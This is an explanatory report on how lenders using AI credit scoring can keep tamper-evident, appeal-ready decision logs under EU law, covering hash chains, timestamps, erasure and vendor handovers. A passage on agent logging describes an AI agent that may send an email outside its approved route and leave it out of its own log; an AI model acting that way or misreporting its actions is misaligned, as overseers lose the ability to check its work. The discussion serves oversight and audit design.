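A decision log is an organisation's ordered collection of decision records. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce logs, but logs that satisfy the Act may lack information needed for an appeal. The lender may also be free to delete them before the appeal ends. It therefore has to decide what to record and how to let an outsider check that nobody has changed the records.

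Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Its listed purposes for the logs are to identify risks and substantial modifications, to let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and to let the deployer monitor it in use; they don't include helping someone challenge a decision. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems it prescribes no format or fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. Article 12 applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

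Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits both duties to logs under each party's own control. If vendor A runs the model on its own servers and the lender only sees results on a dashboard, the lender may have almost nothing to keep. Vendor A would have to keep the logs, but Article 21 gives the authorities, not the applicant, access to them.

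### When six months is too short

Suppose the lender refused the applicant in June 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2028 | The lender refuses the loan, and vendor A logs the score |
| 25 July | The applicant receives her old creditor's letter |
| 31 July | The lender's contract with vendor A ends |
| 8 August | Her appeal arrives |
| 3 October | The lender rejects it |
| 13 December | The six-month minimum ends |
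| 15 January 2029 | She takes her case to an outside body |

The log may no longer exist by January, even though she has not been especially slow. Regulators can take far longer. The 2026 Dutch fine against Uber concerned events going back to 2018.

Financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law requires, so the lender may have to keep them for longer. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants may have no such rule. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after they place it on the market. Years after vendor A deleted the applicant's score, an authority could therefore still read how vendor A designed its model.

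A better retention period is based on the last day on which someone could challenge the decision, including in court. When an appeal arrives, the lender should also stop deleting records, including those of people who have not appealed. Otherwise, it cannot find the 210 refusals that relied on the same old debt data.

### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging in general, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the Act so that a provider who follows it can be presumed to comply. Neither was final in September 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the ISO text had been at a final-draft stage since 28 August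 and that the European draft was still under approval on 29 September.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the ISO standard. Under that draft, normal operation, automated monitoring and human interventions would all trigger logging. Logs would include times, component identifiers, error codes, failed operations and recovery steps. That would help an engineer find out why vendor A's server crashed, but a model that works as designed produces no error code when it uses a debt figure three months out of date. The draft also sets no fixed schema, so vendors A and B could both follow it and produce logs that the lender cannot easily combine.

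The European draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes events that could indicate risks to fundamental rights, which might cover some wrongful refusals, but it has no heading for appeals.

### The record of one refusal

The lender's record for the applicant needs at least these fields.

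| Field | Example | Why an appeal needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | L-2028-04417 | Links the notice, the score and the appeal |
| Time | 13 June 2028, 10:42:07 UTC | Shows which data and rules applied |
| Input snapshot | Debts of €14,200 as of 10 March, with the source, plus every other input | Lets her find the wrong figure |
| Model and configuration | Vendor A's model 5.3, lender's credit policy 12 | Identifies what made the decision |
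| Prompt and retrieved documents | None, because this is a scoring model | Shows what a language model had in front of it |
| Raw output | 0.7134, displayed as 0.71 | Preserves the result before rounding |
| Threshold | 0.72 | Shows how close the decision was |
| Human action and reason | Officer 31 confirmed after 40 seconds: "below threshold" | Shows what the human review consisted of |
| Notice | A copy of the letter, with the date and address | Shows what she could have known |
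| Appeal and result | Received 8 August with the creditor's letter, then the outcome and reasons | Shows whether anyone dealt with her evidence |

The snapshot must contain the actual values, not a link to the customer database. By August the database may show that she has paid off the debt, and a reviewer who followed the link would wonder why anyone had refused her. Horizon's summary reports are a reason to keep the original data as well as any summary.

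Model names are often too vague to be useful. "Vendor A credit score" could refer to a dozen releases, so the lender needs to log the exact version and settings used. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for the process that produced a model, which would let vendor A trace a faulty score back to the data behind it.

A decision made with the help of a language model requires a longer record. If the lender used one to assess her bank statements, it should store the full prompt, including standing instructions, the retrieved documents as they read that day, and the sampling settings. Whether to store the model's written reasoning is less clear. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because it varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and contracts sometimes forbid logging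 it. These are good reasons to leave out reasoning that nobody reads, but any explanation the loan officer saw before refusing her was part of the decision and belongs in the record.

The human fields are the easiest to neglect. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for such work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* asks deployers for evidence of the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention and the escalation route. The 40 seconds in the example would give her a reason to ask which documents the officer had opened, though they would not prove that the officer was careless.

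The lender should never edit the June record. It adds a new entry with the same decision number when her appeal arrives, and another when it decides the appeal. If the debt figure was wrong, the original entry still has to show the wrong figure, because that is what the lender used.

### Why the lender cannot just run the model again

If a lender keeps only the inputs to save storage, it may not be able to reproduce the score when someone appeals. An ordinary scoring model gives the same score every time if the version, inputs and data preparation are identical, but vendor A may have retired that version, and the lender has no copy.

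Language models are less predictable even while they are available. They usually choose each word at random from likely candidates, weighted by probability. If a model recommends refusal in 80 of every 100 runs on the same file, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Turning off the random choice does not always solve this, because computers round numbers as they add them and busy servers may add them in a different order. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A difference that small occasionally changes a word, and then everything after it.

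Repeated runs could still help the applicant by showing that the recommendation was close to arbitrary, but only the stored output can show what the model recommended on 13 June.

The stored output does not show what score vendor A's model would have returned with the correct debt figure. The lender could partly solve this at the time of the decision. Whenever a score falls within 0.03 of the threshold, it could request a second score with the largest debt removed and store both. This would have settled the applicant's case, because the largest debt was the one she had paid off. It would not help someone whose income was wrong, and the lender cannot pay to test every possible mistake. When the second score does not cover the mistake, the reviewer has to judge the corrected file without a score.

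### Recording at the lender's own boundary

Vendor A's dashboard is convenient for looking up a score, but the only record shouldn't be kept there because Vendor A chooses which fields it shows and for how long, and the lender's access may end with the contract.

The lender can instead put a small program, called a gateway, between its own systems and vendor A. The gateway saves each request and answer in the lender's storage before the loan officer sees the score. The lender can also set the gateway to withhold any score it fails to save, so that nobody makes a decision without a record. But then a full disk could stop the lender from making loans.

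The gateway can record only what passes through it. If vendor A gets the debt figure directly from a credit agency, the lender never sees it, so the contract should require vendor A to return, with each score, the data it used and the date of each item. The lender's own loan system has to supply the record of the officer's actions.

The format should be open and documented, so that someone can read the file without vendor A's software. JSON, a common text format, would do, but two JSON files can list the same score and threshold in a different order. The tampering checks below would treat those files as different, even though they mean the same thing. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a binary format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the way numbers are written. The lender could also keep JSON and fix those rules itself.

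### A chain of four records

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes or deletions. Most designs start with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

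In a hash chain, each hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Let each record *r*ᵢ be a score multiplied by 100, let *h*₀ = 0, and let *h*ᵢ be the remainder after dividing 31*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *r*ᵢ by 997. The applicant's record is number 2, with a score of 71. Someone at the lender later changes the score to 64 to make the refusal look less marginal.

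| Record | Score | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 71, changed to 64 | 681 | 674 |
| 3 | 66 | 240 | 23 |
| 4 | 90 | 551 | 803 |

If the employee changes only the score, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 674, but the log shows 681. If the employee replaces 681 with 674, the hash in record 3 no longer matches, and correcting that one creates a mismatch in record 4. To hide the edit, the employee has to rewrite every later hash, which changes the last one from 551 to 803. A forger could easily get around this toy function by adjusting another score to compensate, so real logs use something like SHA-256.

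### Proving one record among a million

To check her record against the latest hash in a chain, the applicant would have to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until only one hash remains. For four records:

- *a* = *H*(*r*₁), *b* = *H*(*r*₂), *c* = *H*(*r*₃), *d* = *H*(*r*₄)
- *p* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), *q* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*)
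- *R* = *H*(*p* ‖ *q*)

*R* is the root. To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the lender gives the applicant that record and two hashes, *a* and *q*. She calculates *b* from her record, *p* from *a* and *b*, and *R* from *p* and *q*. If her result matches the root she already trusts, her record is in the tree exactly as she sees it. If someone has changed her score, *b* is different, and so are *p* and *R*. She does not need to see anyone else's record.

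Each extra hash doubles the number of records the proof can cover. Twenty hashes can cover 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records and take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites an established design that needs about 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. The same idea already protects public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined both methods. Their system groups every 100 events into a tree and chains the trees' roots together, so deleting a whole group leaves a visible gap. They tried editing, deleting and reordering events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last, because each event stored only the hash of the one before it, and no later event stored the final event's hash. The chain and trees together caught them all. The median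 delay was about 48 millionths of a second per event, too short for a loan applicant to notice.

### Why the timestamp must come from outside

Neither method stops someone who controls the whole log. The employee in the example could replace the hashes with 84, 674, 23 and 803, and the new chain would be consistent. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 551, could detect the fraud. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that outsiders still have to trust an operator who runs the log alone.

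The lender therefore needs to send the latest hash to somebody it does not control, such as a timestamping authority that follows the RFC 3161 standard. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns them as a token, without seeing the loan records. The token proves that the hashed data existed by that time, so if an officer writes a reason for the refusal in August, after the appeal arrives, the lender cannot get a June timestamp for it.

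A timestamp also helps when a lender keeps two versions of its log and shows each to a different person. Both versions can be internally consistent. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain and the trees detected none of ten such split histories, but comparing the histories with roots published outside the system detected them all.

Their system publishes the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs. The blockchain stores only a hash and a reference to the previous one, with no event data. At the fees they assumed, publishing once a day would cost less than $1 a year on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and about $2,500 on Ethereum itself. They acknowledge that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust. An applicant has no such agreement with her lender, but a regulator could approve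 a few authorities for all lenders, so most would not need a blockchain.

How often the lender sends its hash also matters, because if it does so only at midnight, someone can rewrite the morning's records before then. The lender could also print the hash of the applicant's record on her refusal notice, so that she holds evidence the lender cannot change.

### A perfect chain can hold false records

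If vendor A returns a wrong debt figure, the chain will preserve it unchanged. This helps the applicant prove what the lender relied on, but it does not make the figure true. The chain will also preserve an entry of "full review completed" from an officer who never opened the file.

A chain also cannot reveal a decision that nobody recorded. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, sends emails to outsiders. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its usual route, the log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Rechecking the agent's log would not show which of these happened.

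Zhao gives a simple proof that an agent's own log can never establish that every email had approval. The same log could come from an agent that sent only approved emails or from one that also sent an unapproved email and left it out. A checker who sees only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so they cannot rule out the unapproved email. With an independent record that captures every email, the checker can tell the two cases apart. Proving a violation is easier, since it takes only one genuine email and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

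An experiment that Zhao cites found the same weakness in software. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

The lender needs a second record of its refusals, kept by someone who does not run the scoring system. The company that prints its letters could supply one. If that company posted 3,000 refusals in a quarter and the decision log contains 2,990, at least ten are missing from the log. The lender should also check that each refusal in the log has a matching letter, because an applicant who was not sent one may never have learned of the decision. Neither check will catch an applicant whom the software rejected without creating a record or a letter, so the lender should also compare both sets of records with the list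 of applications it received.

### Logging what AI agents do

An agent could soon collect the applicant's documents, request her score and write the refusal. A mistake in the first step could then affect all the others, so the record would have to link the steps.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for each action:

1. what the model proposed to do;
2. which rules the software checked, and the results;
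3. whether a person approved it;
4. the command that actually ran;
5. what changed as a result;
6. the documents and earlier outputs the agent used;
7. the versions of its software;
8. which other agent, if any, delegated the task.

Recording the agent's proposal separately from the command that ran is especially useful, because the agent might propose to fetch the applicant's latest debt figure but fetch an old one. Structured fields also make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because it used planted failures and a plain text log instead of a mature commercial product.

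Approval is harder to record well. An agent's own interface may record that an officer clicked "confirm" but not what they confirmed. Zhao wants a separate server to record approvals, along with the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient and the attached file. One approval could cover a batch, since asking people to confirm every action may encourage them to click without thinking. Zhao notes that a draft specification for managing agents' identities, published in September 2026, lists seven minimum audit fields but does not require these details. OWASP, a software security organisation, does call for them in its December 2025 security guidance.

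Other proposals focus on protecting the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals an agent's whole session in a signed package with an RFC 3161 timestamp. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds every permission decision to a single hash chain and lets the operator store the chain's latest hash elsewhere.

There is little evidence yet on how these designs work in real disputes. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly artificial workloads, and Zhao constructed the email case for teaching and has not tested the method. The mathematics of hash chains is well established, but nobody has shown that agent logs help affected people win justified appeals.

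### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

The GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data and in some cases gives people a right to have it erased. But deleting a record from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. Keeping personal data out of the chain solves this problem.

The lender stores the applicant's full record, encrypted, in an ordinary database. The chain contains only the decision number, the time and a hash of the record. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the record or destroys its key. An auditor can still verify the chain, because it never contained the record. In aiAuthZ, the system clears the encrypted data but keeps the row, and adds the deletion to the chain so an auditor can tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

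The hash alone can still reveal what was in the record. If the record held only her name and a score from 0.00 to 1.00, someone who knew her name could hash it with each of the 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The lender should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number with the record.

Destroying a key erases a record only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for its group of 100, so that an operator can show an auditor three events without revealing the other 97. But anyone with the group key can recreate a deleted event key. To erase one applicant's record, the operator has to protect the other 99 records another way and then destroy the group key. A separate random key for each applicant would be simpler for a lender that expects individual erasure requests.

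It is uncertain whether this is enough under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it is, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still identify someone. The lender should at least delete any other list that links decision L-2028-04417 to her name.

Once erased, a record is also no longer useful in an appeal, because the remaining hash proves that the record existed but not what it contained. The GDPR lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims, so the lender can keep the records for open cases, but it should not use that exception to keep every file forever.

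### Renewing the proof as cryptography ages

A log may have to remain trustworthy after the cryptography protecting it is no longer secure. SHA-1, once a standard hash function, became unsafe for this purpose in 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same hash. Signatures can fail too, and someone who learned to forge the timestamping authority's signature in 2031 could create a token dated June 2028.

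The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms, so a lender cannot tell whether its own timestamps are at risk.

The lender can still list the hash functions and signatures its log depends on, and ask its timestamping authority when it will offer post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST's August 2024 post-quantum standards cover signatures and key exchange but not hash functions, so the lender has to check those separately.

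The lender has to renew its timestamps while the old methods are still sound. It uses a newer function to hash the original records, the old hashes and the old timestamp tokens, then obtains a new timestamp with a newer signature. If the lender does this in 2030, a checker in 2031 can see that the June 2028 token existed by 2030, before anyone could have forged it.

The lender has to hash the records themselves as well as their old hashes. If the old hash function fails, a forger could write a different record with the same old hash, and the new timestamp would appear to cover it if it covered only the old hashes. The lender cannot rehash records it has already erased, so those keep only their original protection, but by then nobody should need them for an appeal.

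## Changing vendor without losing the record

A lender can keep a careful decision log for years and still be unable to use it after changing vendor. It loses access to any records held only on the old vendor's servers once its login stops working. Records that the lender copied can also become unreadable.

Suppose the lender has saved a file with an entry for request A-993172, a score of 0.7134 and reason code 17. To use it in an appeal, a reviewer must know that A-993172 is the refused borrower's decision L-2028-04417 and that vendor A was running version 5.3 of its model that day. They must also know that the score is a probability of repaying and that code 17 means "debt too high for income". Vendor A kept the version history, the list of codes and the link between the request and decision numbers. If the file is in vendor A's own format, the reviewer also needs vendor A's software. The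 analyst who knew that vendor A's debt figures often arrived late may have left when the contract ended.

A planned change leaves time to collect all this, but an insolvency may not. If vendor A stops paying its hosting company, the servers may be shut down within days, and the administrator who takes over works mainly for the creditors. A model can also disappear while its vendor is solvent. If vendor A rents a language model from a larger company, that company may withdraw it at short notice for commercial, legal or security reasons. The lender still has its records, but nobody can run the model again.

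### The timetable in the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to change provider and take their data with them. It sets a time limit for each stage of the change (text on EUR-Lex). The dates below assume that the lender gives notice on 1 May 2028 and that each stage takes either the standard maximum time or the minimum allowed.

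| Stage | Limit in the Act | The lender's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | 1 May to 1 July |
| Transition | At most 30 calendar days | 1 July to 31 July |
| Retrieval | At least 30 calendar days | 31 July to 30 August |
| Erasure | After the retrieval period | From 31 August |

The contract stays in force during the transition, and vendor A must give reasonable help. Vendor A can extend the transition to up to seven months if it justifies why 30 days is not technically feasible. The lender can extend the transition once, for as long as the lender considers appropriate.

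The contract must guarantee that vendor A fully erases the customer's data after a successful switch, once the retrieval period or a later agreed period has ended. Erasure protects privacy but also destroys evidence that an appeal may need. The applicant's appeal arrives on 8 August, which leaves the lender 22 days to retrieve anything it forgot to copy. Michalsons, a law firm, warns that this deadline can easily drop out of a migration plan once the new system is live. The lender should agree on a later date before it signs the contract.

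Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge customers no more than its own costs for the switch, and from that day it may charge nothing. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that customers may still have to pay service fees, data charges for using two providers in parallel and the cost of their own migration work. They may also face early termination penalties.

The Act may not cover vendor A. It applies to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. The European Commission's non-binding *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4* (2026) confirms that this includes software used over the internet (software as a service) if it meets the definition. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act’s Switching Framework* considers the position of complex business software much less clear, because customers pay for what the software does rather than for computing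 resources. The Act probably applies if vendor A gives the lender an account on a hosted scoring platform, but if it only sells one score per request, it could argue that it supplies information rather than a service of this kind. Lighter rules apply to a service built mostly for one customer and not offered commercially on a broad scale. The vendor must still export the data but may charge for it.

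### Are a vendor's internal logs exportable?

The customer's right covers "exportable data", which the Act defines as the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service directly or indirectly generates or helps to generate. The definition excludes trade secrets and anything protected by intellectual property rights. It does not mention logs, so whether the right covers a log depends on what the log contains.

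| What vendor A holds | Exportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The details the lender sent | Yes | Input data |
| The score of 0.7134 | Yes | Output data |
| The time, request number and model version | Probably | Metadata from the lender's use |
| The debt figure vendor A fetched from a credit agency | Disputable | Input data, but from a third party |
| The model's internal calculations | Probably not | Likely trade secrets |
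| Logs of changes by vendor A's staff | Doubtful | They concern how the service runs, and some may be sensitive for security |

The debt figure matters most to the applicant. The lender could argue that its use helped generate that record, because its request caused vendor A to fetch the figure. Vendor A could answer with recital 82 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), which excludes "any assets or data" of the provider or a third party. But the definition itself excludes them only if they are trade secrets or protected by intellectual property rights. A recital helps interpret the law but cannot override it, so the lender has the better argument. The credit agency might still claim rights in its database.

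If vendor A handles personal data only on the lender's instructions, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to let the lender choose whether the data is deleted or returned when the service ends. This includes a debt figure about the applicant, which is personal data wherever it came from. If vendor A calculates scores for its own purposes, the lender can't rely on this rule, but the applicant can ask vendor A for a copy of her data.

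Which records the customer can take depends largely on how the vendor drafts its contract. The Data Act requires the contract to list all the data the customer can take, and the categories of data specific to the service's internal functioning that the vendor withholds to protect trade secrets. HLC's *Cloud and Edge Computing Services*, a checklist for providers, advises them to list their non-exportable data while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. A vendor could put "system logs" on that list and withhold everything in them, including the model version. Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts* recommends checking older definitions of "customer data" against the Act. A definition that covers only what the customer uploads would exclude the score, because the system produces it.

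The Act forbids exclusions that impede or delay switching, but this protects old evidence only weakly, because the lender can start using vendor B without knowing why it refused anyone in June. If the lender and vendor A disagree, they can go to a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide and whose decision binds them only if both agreed to that beforehand. Vendor A might erase the disputed logs after 30 days, so the lender should first get its written promise to preserve them.

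### Amendments under negotiation

The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026 did not change these Data Act rules. ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes it as an amendment to the AI Act. The changes to the Data Act are in a separate proposal, on which the member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that Parliament still had not agreed its position in November and that EU leaders want to finish by the end of 2027.

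National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains two exemptions in an earlier compromise text from the Council. Both concern contracts made on or before 12 September 2025, and neither applies to providers of basic infrastructure such as servers. One would cover services that the provider has mostly adapted to a particular customer. The other would cover small and medium-sized providers, including "small mid-caps". The limits on switching charges would still apply, but a lender with an old contract with a small vendor could lose its statutory right to an orderly exit until that contract expired.

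The proposal would also strengthen trade-secret protection, but National Law Review describes this as a change for data from connected devices, so it would not directly narrow the definition of exportable data. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants to go much further and exclude all software as a service from the switching rules. The lender could then rely only on its contract and other laws.

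### Exit plans under DORA

EU banks, insurers and many other financial firms have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. According to A-Team Insight, the Data Act complements DORA. Article 28 of DORA requires these firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must document their exit plans, sufficiently test them and periodically review them. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data without disrupting their business. Credit scoring probably qualifies as critical or important for a lender that cannot lend without it.

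Article 30 requires contracts for technology services to ensure that the firm can recover its data in an easily accessible format if the vendor becomes insolvent, closes or loses the contract. For critical or important functions, the contract must also include audit rights and an adequate transition period.

DORA is meant to keep financial firms running, so a bank could pass a test of its exit plan by moving all new applications to vendor B, without opening any old refusals. The bank can fix this by including an appeal against an old refusal in the test. Some lenders that are not banks fall outside DORA and need to put the same protections in their contracts.

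### Terms to agree before signing

The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can start from the standard clauses in the European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025), which are modular and cover software as a service. But the clauses leave out the GDPR's requirements. The Commission also advises companies to add terms on matters the Data Act does not address, which include appeals by affected people.

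| Term | What the lender should ask for |
|---|---|
| Ownership of records | The lender may keep and use every input, output, version number and reason, including data that vendor A obtained elsewhere |
| Continuous export | Vendor A sends each record with the score, not in one batch at the end |
| Format | An open format, with the meaning of every field, code and score |
| Retention after termination | Vendor A keeps anything it has not exported until the last appeal deadline, and tells the lender before erasing it |
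| Help with old appeals | For three years, vendor A answers questions within ten working days and reruns the old version at a fixed price |
| Audit access | The lender, its auditor or a regulator can inspect relevant logs, even after the contract ends |
| Notice of model changes | Vendor A gives 60 days' notice of a new version and immediate notice of faults, including faults it discovers after the contract ends |

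Continuous export is the most valuable of these, because it needs no cooperation from a vendor that has gone bankrupt or fallen out with the lender. Owning the records does not help a lender answer an appeal if it cannot reach the server that holds them.

The duty to report faults after termination is easy to forget. If vendor A learns in September that its debt data were late all spring, it has no commercial reason to tell a former customer, and the lender would not know to look for the other 210 refusals that relied on old figures.

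The lender could ask vendor A to place a copy of the model with an escrow agent, a third party that releases it in agreed circumstances such as insolvency. This suits a small scoring model that runs on an ordinary computer, but is unlikely to work for a language model that vendor A rents. A released copy is also of little use without the data preparation code and someone who can run the model.

### The handover, step by step

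Suppose the lender has made 120,000 decisions with vendor A over three years. Its named owner approves the change before the lender gives notice on 1 May. The handover then goes as follows.

1. **Inventory.** Staff list every place that holds part of a decision record, such as vendor A's servers, the lender's gateway, the loan system and the officers' shared folders. They also list open appeals, known faults and the people who can explain them.

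2. **Export.** The lender copies the records together with the code lists, manuals, release notes and any software needed to read them. It stores the original files unchanged and works on a copy. It exports again after vendor A's last decision, because an export from 1 June would miss the applicant's refusal on 13 June.

3. **Counts and hashes.** The export contains 120,000 records, exactly as many as the loan system. But when staff compare decision numbers, they find that 25 decisions appear twice and 25 are missing, which the matching totals had hidden. They ask vendor A for the missing ones. They then compare the hashes of the exported records with those in the lender's own log, after putting both sets into the same format.

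4. **Identifiers.** A permanent table links vendor A's request numbers to the lender's decision numbers, and the lender's customer numbers to vendor B's. Nobody replaces an old number with a new one in the original record.

5. **Parallel running.** From 15 May to 14 June, vendor A's scores still decide applications while vendor B scores the same people without affecting them. This reveals missing inputs and shows what vendor B's scores mean in practice. Vendor A might try to bill the data transfer as parallel use, which the Data Act lets it charge for at cost, so the lender should settle this beforehand.

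6. **Sign-off.** On 14 June the owner records which checks the lender ran, what failed and who will fix it, then lets vendor B take over the next day. At TSB, the board received an executive's assurance without the supplier's letter behind it, so the owner should attach the results.

7. **Trial appeal.** In the first days of August, someone outside the project picks an old refusal and writes an appeal with a planted error in the debt figure. A reviewer who did not work on the handover has to find the input, score, model version and reason without using vendor A's systems. If the reviewer fails, the lender still has until 30 August to get what is missing.

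The trial comes after the sign-off because it tests what the lender can do once vendor A has gone. The owner should confirm that vendor A may erase its copy only after the trial succeeds. Even if one trial succeeds, another file might have a gap, so it makes sense to test a few refusals from different years and model versions.

### Why a new score is not a review

Suppose vendors A and B both scored 3,000 applicants during parallel running.

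| | Vendor B would approve | Vendor B would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A approved | 1,950 | 150 |
| Vendor A refused | 150 | 750 |

The lender would have approved 150 of the 900 people it refused if it had used vendor B's scores instead of vendor A's, although both models had the same information about them. If the lender decided appeals by running applicants through vendor B's model, it would reverse about a sixth of these refusals even if no file contained a mistake.

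The applicant claims that the lender used a wrong debt figure in June. To test that, the reviewer has to compare

*p̂*ᴬ(*x̃*) with *p̂*ᴬ(*x*),

where *p̂*ᴬ is vendor A's model, *x̃* is the data the lender used and *x* is the correct data for the same day. Her claim succeeds if the second score reaches the lender's old threshold of 0.72. Running her current details through vendor B's model gives *p̂*ᴮ(*x*′), where *x*′ is her data in August, and the lender compares the result with a new threshold. The model, the data and the threshold have all changed, so nobody can tell which of them caused a different answer.

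The lender could get a second opinion by running vendor B's model on the corrected June data. If that model approved her, there would be some reason to doubt the original refusal, much as there is when equally good models disagree. But the reviewer would still need to examine the debt figure, and a refusal by vendor B's model would not show that vendor A's model would also have refused her with the corrected data.

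The lender can legitimately use Vendor B's score after the review. If it reverses the refusal, it still has to check that the applicant can afford the loan now. It should tell her that this is a separate decision, and a worse score from a stricter model should not be enough to refuse her again.

### The appeal, without and with the handover

The applicant's letter arrives on 8 August 2028, almost two months after the lender started using vendor B.

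Without these steps, an officer doesn't open her appeal in the shared mailbox until 4 September. The officer's login to vendor A's dashboard no longer works, and vendor A says it erased her data on 31 August, as the contract required. The lender's customer database now shows that she has paid off her largest debt, so the officer cannot see which figure vendor A used. The officer has only the refusal letter, which gives her debts as the reason.

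The officer runs her details through vendor B's model. It scores her 598, partly because she moved house in July, and the lender requires 620. On 3 October the lender writes that she does not meet its current criteria. She has now had two refusals, and nobody has considered her creditor's letter. If she goes to an outside body in January, the lender will have no record to defend itself with, and the body may hold that against the lender. The other people refused over old debt figures still do not know that the figures were old.

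**With these steps**, the letter reaches an address that belongs to the owner's role. The reviewer looks up L-2028-04417 and finds that the lender used debts of €14,200 as of 10 March. The creditor's letter shows that she repaid €6,000 of that on 2 April, more than two months before the refusal. The second score the lender stored in June, which left out her largest debt, was 0.7481.

The reviewer reverses the refusal on 17 August and explains that the lender used an out-of-date figure. After an affordability check, the lender offers her the loan on the terms available in June. This is the third reversal that quarter caused by the same fault in vendor A's data, so the owner receives an alert and reopens the 210 refusals. Vendor A's contract still requires it to help with these.

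A good record does not guarantee that she wins. If the second score had been 0.7190, the lender could reasonably have upheld the refusal, and she would at least have known that somebody had tested her claim. If there had been no second score and vendor A could not rerun the model, the reviewer would have had to judge the corrected file directly. When the score was close and the wrong figure clearly mattered, the lender should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, because only the lender could have kept the evidence.

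### Cost, trade secrets and small lenders

Storing the records costs little. At 50 kilobytes each, 120,000 records take up 6 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Records that include bank statements or a language model's prompts are larger, but the main costs are a month of paying two vendors, the staff time for matching records and vendor A's charge for later help. A lender that cannot afford everything should first pay for continuous export and the trial appeal. Parallel running mostly protects future applicants, so shortening it does less harm to old appeals than cutting either of those.

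Vendor A may object that its records would reveal how its model works. This concern is serious for a complete archive, because vendor B could use 120,000 sets of inputs and scores to train a model that imitates vendor A's. The lender can keep the archive where vendor B has no access and promise not to use it for training. A reviewer needs only one applicant's record at a time. Vendor A has a good reason to withhold its model's internal calculations but a much weaker one to withhold the debt figure. If it still refuses, a court or data protection authority can decide how much the applicant may see, as in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

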